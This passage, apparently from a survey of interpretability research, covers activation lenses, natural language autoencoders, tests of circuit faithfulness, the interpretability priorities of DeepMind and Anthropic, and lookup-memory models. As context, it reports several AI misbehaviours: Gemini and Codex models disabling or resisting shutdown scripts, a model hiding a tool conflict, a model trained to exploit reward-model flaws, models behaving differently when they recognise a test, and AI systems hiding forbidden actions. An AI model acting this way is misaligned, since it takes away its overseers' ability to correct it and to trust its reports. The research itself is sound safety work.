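The derivative is a matrix that describes how a small change in the residual stream $h$ at layer $l$ and position $t$ shifts the final vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 texts to get $J_l$. Multiplying an activation by $J_l$ translates it into the final layer's terms, and applying the stored token vectors $W_U$ then gives a ranked list of words. If $J_l$ leaves every vector unchanged, this method is the same as the logit lens.

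The averaging matters because the same concept has different effects on different prompts. A push towards "spider" might raise the score of "8" in a question about legs and "web" in a question about homes. In both cases, the push also makes the model more likely to mention spiders at some point, and the average mostly keeps that shared effect.

Including later positions also matters because a model can look up "basketball" at the word "Jordan", well before it writes the answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including later positions.

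### Reading the early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens mostly produces noise. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether those layers contain no readable concepts or the lens fails to find them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that the noise comes at least partly from the lens. The J-lens computes derivatives backwards from the last layer, so errors can build up before it reaches the early ones. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating some non-linear parts of the network, such as the factor that rescales the residual stream, as constants.

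In the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens found "basketball" at "Jordan" in layer 4, while the J-lens found it only in layer 20. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at "sushi" in layer 2 and the J-lens found it in layer 14. Removing the R-lens directions for intermediate answers reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions in nearly all the models tested. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models.

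Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October. It corrects a second source of noise, which comes from token positions whose erratic derivatives distort the average. The lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens correction and filters out spurious words. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

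These lenses may not work well in small models. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after the J-lens was refitted on 150 texts instead of 30. A shortage of texts probably wasn't the cause, since Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 to beat the logit lens in Sonnet 4.5, and the outside reviewer's team replicated several of their findings in Qwen 3.6 27B with 25.

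### Testing an unwritten step

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" in its middle layers, according to the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, similar swaps produced the predicted new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

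Swapping the intermediate answer typically took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the final answer, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. If the intermediate swap had worked only because the "ant" direction already contained some of "6", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

The researchers also asked Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens list in that order, in successively higher layers. Activation patching showed that each value affected the answer at the depth where it had appeared in the lens.

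The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero at the strongest setting, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Recognising a fact may depend less on these directions than producing it does, so the results don't support a simple rule that reasoning uses them and recall doesn't.

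### Natural language autoencoders

The J-lens lists single tokens. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them, and a concept that takes several tokens to name may not appear at all. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) introduced a tool that writes full descriptions of activations.

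A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat h$. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

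$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The verbaliser writes nonsense at first, so the researchers begin by training both models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gives a score of about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, which is evidence that the two models aren't passing information through a hidden code.

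Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five kinds of information that they expected the activations to contain. Performance improved during training, though sometimes only a little. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that access to activations is necessary.

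In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made that comparison by asking Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. It evidently represented information that it couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an NLA would have less room to help a stronger model on the same test.

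They also looked for unwritten reasoning by making Qwen answer mathematics problems immediately. A judge checked whether the NLA's description of the last activation before the answer mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. Scores rose early in training and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving. Even when the description mentioned a plausible technique, the model may not have used it.

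### An audit of a wrong tool result

During a pre-release audit, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to it. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and when it answered, they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the conflicting answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

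### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Its training examples pair activations with questions whose answers are known from the original text. An investigator can ask about a property that an NLA might leave out of its description, but the question can suggest an answer. If asked whether a model was thinking of Texas, an oracle might say yes because the question mentions Texas. A mention of Texas in an NLA's description is better evidence because no question prompted it.

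Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles for Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewording could move their scores by 10% in either direction. Given an activation from a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a confident but irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers blame some of these problems on their basic training method, which used a single, narrow set of questions.

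### How a translation can mislead

NLAs often invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

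An investigator can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding statements that a judge could verify. They used the reward only briefly, because longer training with it made the descriptions vague.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what it does. Suppose the verbaliser writes "carrying the 1" whenever a model adds 36 and 59, but the model doesn't carry anything. If the phrase always accompanies the same activation, the reconstructor can still learn to rebuild that activation perfectly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares each rebuilt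 activation with activations from other texts to measure how much similarity occurs by chance. This helps to interpret the reconstruction score, but wouldn't expose the false claim about carrying.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, propose a reconstructor that models the range of activations that would fit a description instead of predicting a single best guess. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this limited the growth of invented claims during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so this growth may depend on the model or the training method.

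The verbaliser can also add its own knowledge to a description. It starts as a copy of the model, so its weights probably contain the same facts. If an activation identifies only Michael Jordan, the verbaliser could add "basketball" from memory, and an investigator might then conclude that the original model had already looked up his sport. A linear lens is less prone to this error because it can't look up further facts, though its fixed matrix can still reflect associations between words.

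The same uncertainty affects one of the NLA's main results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers. An auditing agent with an NLA could identify this as the cause of the model's behaviour without searching the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the fictional study that had taught the model about the flaws. But the verbaliser started from the altered model and had inherited its knowledge of the study, so the details in these descriptions may not have come from the activation, although they were useful to the auditor.

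A concept can also be present without affecting the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the J-lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When the model was asked to name a famous author, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap.

Sonnet 4.5 could evidently also use information about line length in a form that the J-lens couldn't read. It wrapped lines of text at roughly the right width while the lens showed no numbers. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. Changing values in the forties to the sixties made the answer 65 but didn't affect where the model wrapped the text. NLAs may have similar blind spots, since an activation might contain some information that the verbaliser can't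 put into words.

An omission from an NLA's explanation is also weak evidence that the omitted content is absent from the model's internal state. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The NLA's explanations left out this suspicion, even at tokens next to the written statement.

### Checking a description

The strongest check, which NLAs also allow, is to change the proposed concept and predict the result. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the NLA described that plan before the model wrote the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. At a suitable strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time.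 An edit can fail even when the description is right, because the reconstruction may be poor or the plan may matter more in another layer.

An investigator can check whether an activation adds information beyond the original text by giving that text to another model and asking it the same question. A commenter on the outside review tested whether the J-lens could detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-frequency method scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the commenter had required in advance. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that NLAs predicted whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour no better than the transcript alone did.

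Agreement between two tools is most useful as evidence when they work differently. An NLA and the J-lens both depend on how the model relates activations to words, so they could be wrong in the same way. The attribution graph for 491 was more independent evidence because it traced influences through the model.

Even a correct description of an internal state is only part of an explanation. Reading "basketball" at "Jordan" in layer 4 suggests that the model has already recalled the sport, but doesn't show which weights stored it or what they store about other athletes. Reading 21, 42 and 49 in order shows the unwritten steps, but not how the model adds 4 and 17. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes training a verbaliser on the difference between the input and output of several layers. The verbaliser would describe what the layers changed, but might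 still not explain how they computed the change.

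## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and complete

Attribution graphs, circuits of neurons and patching results are meant to explain how a model produced an answer. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model does, and complete if it includes everything that matters for the answer. Many convincing explanations have failed on one of these points, and knowing how they failed helps us decide what to check in a new one.

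### Does it account for enough?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders never reproduce a model's activations exactly. The difference is called the reconstruction error, and researchers usually measure its effect by putting the reconstructed activations into the model and recording how much worse the model predicts text.

This result can make an autoencoder look better than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and it rises to 10 when researchers set one layer's output to zero and to 2.4 when they replace that output with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has avoided 95% of the increase. But each further reduction in loss takes more training than the last, so getting from 2.4 to 2.0 may have taken most of the model's training.

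*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) therefore converted the loss into training compute. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but replied that the right conversion is hard to find. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 10% of the compute for GPT-4 with one layer replaced by a 16-million-feature autoencoder. Tracing a circuit requires replacing several layers, which can increase the loss further.

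Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error isn't just noise. The missing concepts could include a rare fact or a dangerous plan, and leaving it out would barely change the average loss.

Transcoders have the same problem. In the 18-layer model described earlier, replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder changed the most likely next token on about half of the test prompts. Attribution graphs correct for this with error terms, but nobody knows what an error term represents, so any influence through one stays unexplained.

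Lindsey and colleagues could satisfactorily explain about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure reflects their own judgement of whether they had learned something, so it doesn't measure how much of the computation the graphs captured. They said that even in the successful cases, their findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

An attribution graph also isn't enough to calculate the model's answer. It records how strongly one part of the model influenced another on one prompt. Some graphs estimate this influence from gradients, which can be misleading. If an attention head already gives 99.9% of its attention to one word, a small change in that word's score has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. But removing whatever produced the score could still shift the head's attention to other words.

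### Does it use the model's own parts?

A substitute can give the right outputs while computing them differently from the model. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an investigator invents a separate component for every training prompt and chooses each one to reproduce the model's output. The components match the model perfectly on those prompts, but they are a lookup table that the investigator could have built without looking at the model's internals.

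Real substitutes show a milder form of this, called feature splitting. A transcoder with more features can replace one broad feature with several that each cover fewer contexts. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged their transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, many of the extra features were fragments of existing ones. An investigator who found a separate feature for each of four contexts might wrongly conclude that the model treats those contexts differently.

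Explanations built from a model's standard parts, such as attention heads, can also divide the model in the wrong places. In a small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one head put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so it would normally be called a previous-token head. But the weights responsible for this behavior were spread across several heads in the layer. Removing one small piece of those weights greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them.

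An explanation can identify the right features and still be wrong about how they connect. Features share the limited dimensions of the residual stream, so two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Many of the weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. An explanation based on the weights alone could therefore describe a mechanism that never operates.

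### Did the patch use the normal pathway?

Activation patching can also mislead, even though it acts on the original model. A patch can change the answer in the predicted way through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023 for subspace patching, in which researchers replace an activation's component along one chosen direction and leave the rest unchanged.

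A network with three hidden units shows how it happens. The network receives a number $x$ and returns the same number:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first unit contains $x$, but the output does not depend on that unit. The second is dormant because it is always zero, though a nonzero value would strongly affect the output.

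Suppose a researcher patches the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, which mixes the first two units. In a normal run with $x = 1$, the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1). In the run that supplies the patch, $x = 5$ and the vector is (5, 0, 5). Along the chosen direction, the second run exceeds the first by (2, 2, 0), so the patched vector is (3, 2, 1). The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which is what the researcher would expect if the network stored $x$ along this direction. But the patch produced that output by activating the dormant second unit with information from the disconnected first unit, and it left the third unit unchanged.

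The researcher can expose the illusion by patching the units separately. Patching the first changes nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching the second changes nothing because it is zero in both runs. Patching the third gives 5. A direction is suspect if its effect disappears when the researcher removes the part that can't affect later layers. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because the search selects for the size of the effect, regardless of how the direction produces it.

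Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a grammatical task and in factual recall. They also linked it to rank-one edits such as ROME, which can work through a pathway that was dormant for the original fact. This helps explain why, as described earlier, Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied that the proposed definition would also count some sound explanations as illusions. The toy network still shows that a successful patch isn't enough to identify the mechanism a network normally uses.

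### Does it survive hostile testing?

Researchers often test a circuit by keeping its parts and switching off everything else at once, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic and Arora and colleagues did for verbs. This checks only one combination of removals. Adversarial parameter decomposition, a method from Bushnaq and colleagues, searches for the combination that does the most harm.

It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original:

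$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The pieces can outnumber the original matrix's rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix, and training keeps $\Delta$ small.

For every token position, a second network gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The researchers then run the model with weakened weights:

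$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top} + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \qquad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength, but weakening a piece with an importance of 0 by any amount, or removing it, should hardly change the output. Training rewards low importance, so that each input needs few pieces, and penalises changes in the output. It tries some combinations of the strengths $m_c$ at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible. A further penalty discourages pieces that matter on many inputs, so that a single piece doesn't combine unrelated functions.

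A case with two pieces shows why the choice of combination matters. Suppose that after "The princess lost", the rest of the model gives "her" a score of 3 and "his" a score of 1. Piece A adds 3 to the score for "his", and piece B subtracts 3 from it. If these are the only two candidates, the probabilities are:

| Pieces kept | Score for "her" | Score for "his" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
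| A and B | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| B only | 3 | −2 | 99% |
| A only | 3 | 4 | 27% |

Removing both pieces together is harmless, so both would appear unimportant in a test that removes everything outside the circuit. But removing either one alone changes the output, so both are important under the stricter test. The explanation then has to include both the piece that pushes towards "his" and the piece that cancels it.

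This also affects whether explanations of different prompts can be combined. Suppose the explanation of the princess prompt leaves out both A and B, and another prompt needs A but not B. Combining the two explanations gives a model with A and without B, which would answer "his" for the princess. An explanation that holds under any combination of removals doesn't have this problem, because adding a piece from another explanation can't make it fail.

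### What hostile testing found

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out its embedding tables. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and each token position needed 205 of them on average, or about 2%. The decomposition was less accurate when it had to rely on only the important pieces. The last column of this table shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

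| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

A rise of 0.23 in the loss therefore cost the equivalent of almost nine-tenths of the training.

The researchers then looked for the pieces behind one prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 58.6%. An ordinary search, which removed all the other pieces together, found a circuit of only six. Four carried the idea of a female person from "princess" to "lost", and the other two responded to the verb and made a pronoun more likely. A search that used hostile testing kept 150 pieces.

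| Circuit | All other pieces removed | Worst combination found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 89.5% | Less than 0.05% |
| 150 pieces | About 100% | 44.3% |

The six-piece circuit also passed a small test on a new prompt, producing "her" after "The lady lost". But it gave "her" a much higher probability than the full model did, a warning sign that it had left out the parts that favour other words and the parts that suppress them. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same fault in much published work on circuits. Even the 150-piece circuit is incomplete, as the drop to 44.3% shows, and the researchers didn't try to understand all of it.

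The whole decomposition has a similar weakness. A search for a harmful combination of pieces to weaken was limited to pieces that the method considered unimportant to some degree. After 20 steps, the model's predictions differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no difference, and after 320 steps they differed by 40.2.

Requiring an explanation to survive every possible attack may be too strict, however. Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each shift a score by 0.001, half of them up and half down, so that together they cancel. An attacker who removes the downward half shifts the score by 5, even though no piece has a real function on that prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness an explanation needs, and suggest testing the removals that someone might make in practice.

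The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a piece that was active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its output direction with the one for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This is useful evidence about the piece's role because the researchers predicted the effect from their description of the piece and didn't train the model to produce it.

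Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples achieved the change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, LoRA did better than the edit on text near the emoticons but worse on other text. The researchers acknowledge that the case they picked was easy because the model had several pieces devoted to emoticons.

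The comparison with transcoders was also mixed. When each method used its standard training, the decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. When the researchers matched the training objectives, the decomposition was no longer consistently better, though it did better on tests that differed from its training. Giving it up to four times its usual capacity didn't increase the number of parts it used, so it seems to avoid feature splitting.

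### Does it hold for other inputs and larger models?

An explanation that works on one set of prompts may describe only those prompts. Nanda, Engels and colleagues found that a classifier built from a few readable autoencoder features mostly did no better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. They had expected it to do better because it would rely on the right concepts.

Explanations can also fail to transfer between models. The same team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, which supported confusion as the explanation. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally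 resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so confusion does not fully explain the behaviour in other models.

Model size is a separate obstacle. Parameter decomposition has reached 67 million parameters, while the largest models have thousands of times as many. If the circuit for one pronoun in a four-layer model has 150 pieces, a person can't expect to read the circuit behind a page of legal argument. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate the work. Until someone does, results from small models are evidence that a method can work, but only weak evidence about the mechanisms of large ones.

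### How the laboratories responded

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with what it calls proxy tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

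Much of the argument comes from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team had spent months lowering the reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be, or what lowering it would make possible. They learned more from practical tasks, where autoencoders were good at discovering unexpected things inside a model, but simpler methods usually did better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

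One of the team's main examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of the model to show that the original result was misleading. Autoencoder features worked no better than the simple direction.

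The example raises the same doubt as a successful patch. If the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't think this happened, but they list it as something to check. A practical result therefore still depends partly on understanding why the intervention worked.

Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A year later, on December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was working well enough for Anthropic to use such tools in its monitoring, though not yet as a main safeguard.

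The other reasons were more urgent. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and someone had to find out why. The team still does basic research, including on how models think and how training generalises.

### The case for continuing

Neither laboratory argues that full reverse-engineering is impossible. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want it to be one bet among many, and agree that some researchers should pursue it. They think networks have some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Most successes so far have come from studying the clear structure. In the princess circuit, six readable pieces gave the right answer but left out much of what the model was doing, which suggests why the messy rules matter too.

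Partial understanding may not be enough to rule out a hidden mechanism. A monitor that detects known kinds of deception can miss a new kind, and success on past models doesn't guarantee that it will work on the next one. A complete account of a model's computation could in principle show that the model had no other mechanism. Existing methods are far from producing such an account, but no collection of proxy tasks could rule out other mechanisms.

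Critics also worry about which research practical tests favour. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods that look inside models will have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so projects will survive by improving a score rather than by producing understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind announcement pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be used for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that open-ended research can lead to the most important discoveries. But they reply that researchers already favour it because they enjoy it, and should reconsider after a few weeks without a testable result.

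Some of the best evidence for continuing came after DeepMind's decision. The adversarial form of parameter decomposition appeared in May 2026, and that autumn Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap reported that neurons are more readable than most researchers had thought. If they are right, part of the earlier disappointment came from the substitutes rather than the networks themselves. But Anthropic changed its priorities after those results were public, and nobody has yet fully explained even a small language model trained on ordinary text.

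## Training models that are easier to inspect

A developer who controls training can choose a structure that is easier to inspect, instead of having to explain whatever structure training happens to produce. Some recent models keep many of their facts in a separate table, where an investigator can see which entries the model reads for a given prompt. Others have so few connections that a person can follow a simple calculation from start to finish.

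### A lookup table inside the transformer

An ordinary transformer has no direct way to look up a name. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to the person in "Diana, Princess of Wales". The paper's alternative is Engram, a lookup memory developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University.

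At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A hash function maps each group to a row in a table. As a simplified example, suppose "Michael" is token 17, "Jordan" is token 42 and the table has ten rows. The function multiplies the first number by 3, adds the second and keeps the last digit. The total is 93, so the model reads row 3. If "Paul" is token 20 and "Smith" is token 33, "Paul Smith" also gives 93, so the model reads the same row.

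To limit the harm from such collisions, Engram uses eight hash functions for each group length, each with its own table. A second function that multiplies by 7 gives 161 for Michael Jordan and 173 for Paul Smith, so the two names map to different rows in its table.

The model joins all these rows into one vector, $e$, and adds some of it to the residual stream $h$. A gate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount:

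$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, W_V e$$

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The gate compares the rows with the model's representation of the rest of the text, so it can suppress a row that doesn't fit the context. The formula omits a small step that mixes neighbouring positions. Cheng and colleagues put the module only in layers 2 and 15 of their 30-layer model.

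The researchers tested the design by comparing two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and trained on the same text. One had 72 experts per layer for the router to choose from. The other had 55, and the 5.7 billion parameters this saved went into the tables.

| Test | Without tables | With tables |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
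| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Scores for plain factual recall rose least. Cheng and colleagues think the tables help with reasoning because the early layers no longer have to assemble names and set phrases. In support, they found that activations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model. Similar activations don't prove that the layers do the same work, but if the model identifies names sooner, more layers remain for a second lookup, which often comes too late in ordinary models.

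### Switching the table off

When Cheng and colleagues removed the tables' output from the trained model, it kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text. They focused on these two extremes and gave no separate results for reasoning, because the model had never run without its tables and the disruption would make results on mixed tasks hard to interpret.

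DeepSeek (2026) built Engram into a large released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion ordinary parameters and another 196 billion in Engram's memory tables. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set these tables to zero, and the model's PopQA score fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed, but many more of the facts were wrong. Unless all the remaining correct answers were guesses, the ordinary weights still supply some facts.

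These experiments don't show that the missing facts were all in the tables. Removing the rows would also block recall if the rows only identified a name and ordinary weights then used that identification to look up facts about the person.

Chen and colleagues also found that the gates tend to open widest for rare names. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and 0.20–0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When they used about one bit to store each number in the tables, the model's answer changed from Anthony Burgess to Ellen Gilchrist.

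An investigator can list the table rows that the model will read for a prompt, because the row numbers depend only on the text. The list doesn't show how much each row will matter. For one row that the model reads at "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

The list also doesn't show what the rows mean, because each row is an unlabeled vector. Collisions force unrelated phrases to share a row, as *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) points out. A row for "Michael Jordan" would also have to be used for questions about his sport, his birthplace and his team, so other parts of the model must still select the right attribute.

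A model built with a separate memory table may not use it to store facts. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two small models trained with a memory of this kind. In both, the gates closed during training. Deleting the larger model's table, which had 1.77 billion parameters, changed the loss on new text by less than 0.001.

### Editing the table

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes facts by altering only the table. As in ROME, the method first searches for a change at the last token of the subject's name that makes the model give the new answer. It then divides this change among the rows the model reads there.

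The division is difficult because the rows belong to short runs of tokens and not to facts. If the subject is "Alex", the model reads one row for "of Alex" and another for "is Alex", so an edit to the first may fail when someone rewords the question. Cai and colleagues therefore have the model write several versions of each question and update the rows for all of them together. They choose the updates $u_j$ that minimise

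$$\sum_p \Big\lVert \sum_{j \in p} u_j - b_p \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2$$

Here $b_p$ is the change that wording $p$ needs, and the inner sum runs over the rows that this wording uses. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common runs of tokens because changing their rows affects more unrelated text. Suppose a wording needs a change of 1 and uses two rows, a common one with a penalty of 0.9 and a rare one with a penalty of 0.1. The best updates put most of the change in the rare row, about 0.83, and only about 0.09 in the common row.

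The table shows results on CounterFact, a standard set of false statements for testing edits. MoEEdit, a rival method, edits the ordinary weights.

| Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning the subject's table rows | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

When the model wrote out its reasoning, EngramEdit's accuracy on multi-step questions that depended on the new facts was nearly three times that of the best rival method. It therefore seems to avoid much of the ripple problem that affected earlier edits. But on a second dataset, ZsRE, EngramEdit lowered accuracy on unrelated facts from 41.6% to 38.3%, while most rival methods that changed ordinary weights raised it.

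As with ROME, a successful edit doesn't show where the old fact was stored. It could still be in the ordinary weights, overridden by the new rows.

### Memory layers and external databases

*Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) describes another kind of built-in memory, which replaces some of the MLP layers. The model compares its current vector $q$ with several million learned keys, picks the few that match best and blends their values:

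$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} s_i v_i, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_{\text{top } k}\, q)$$

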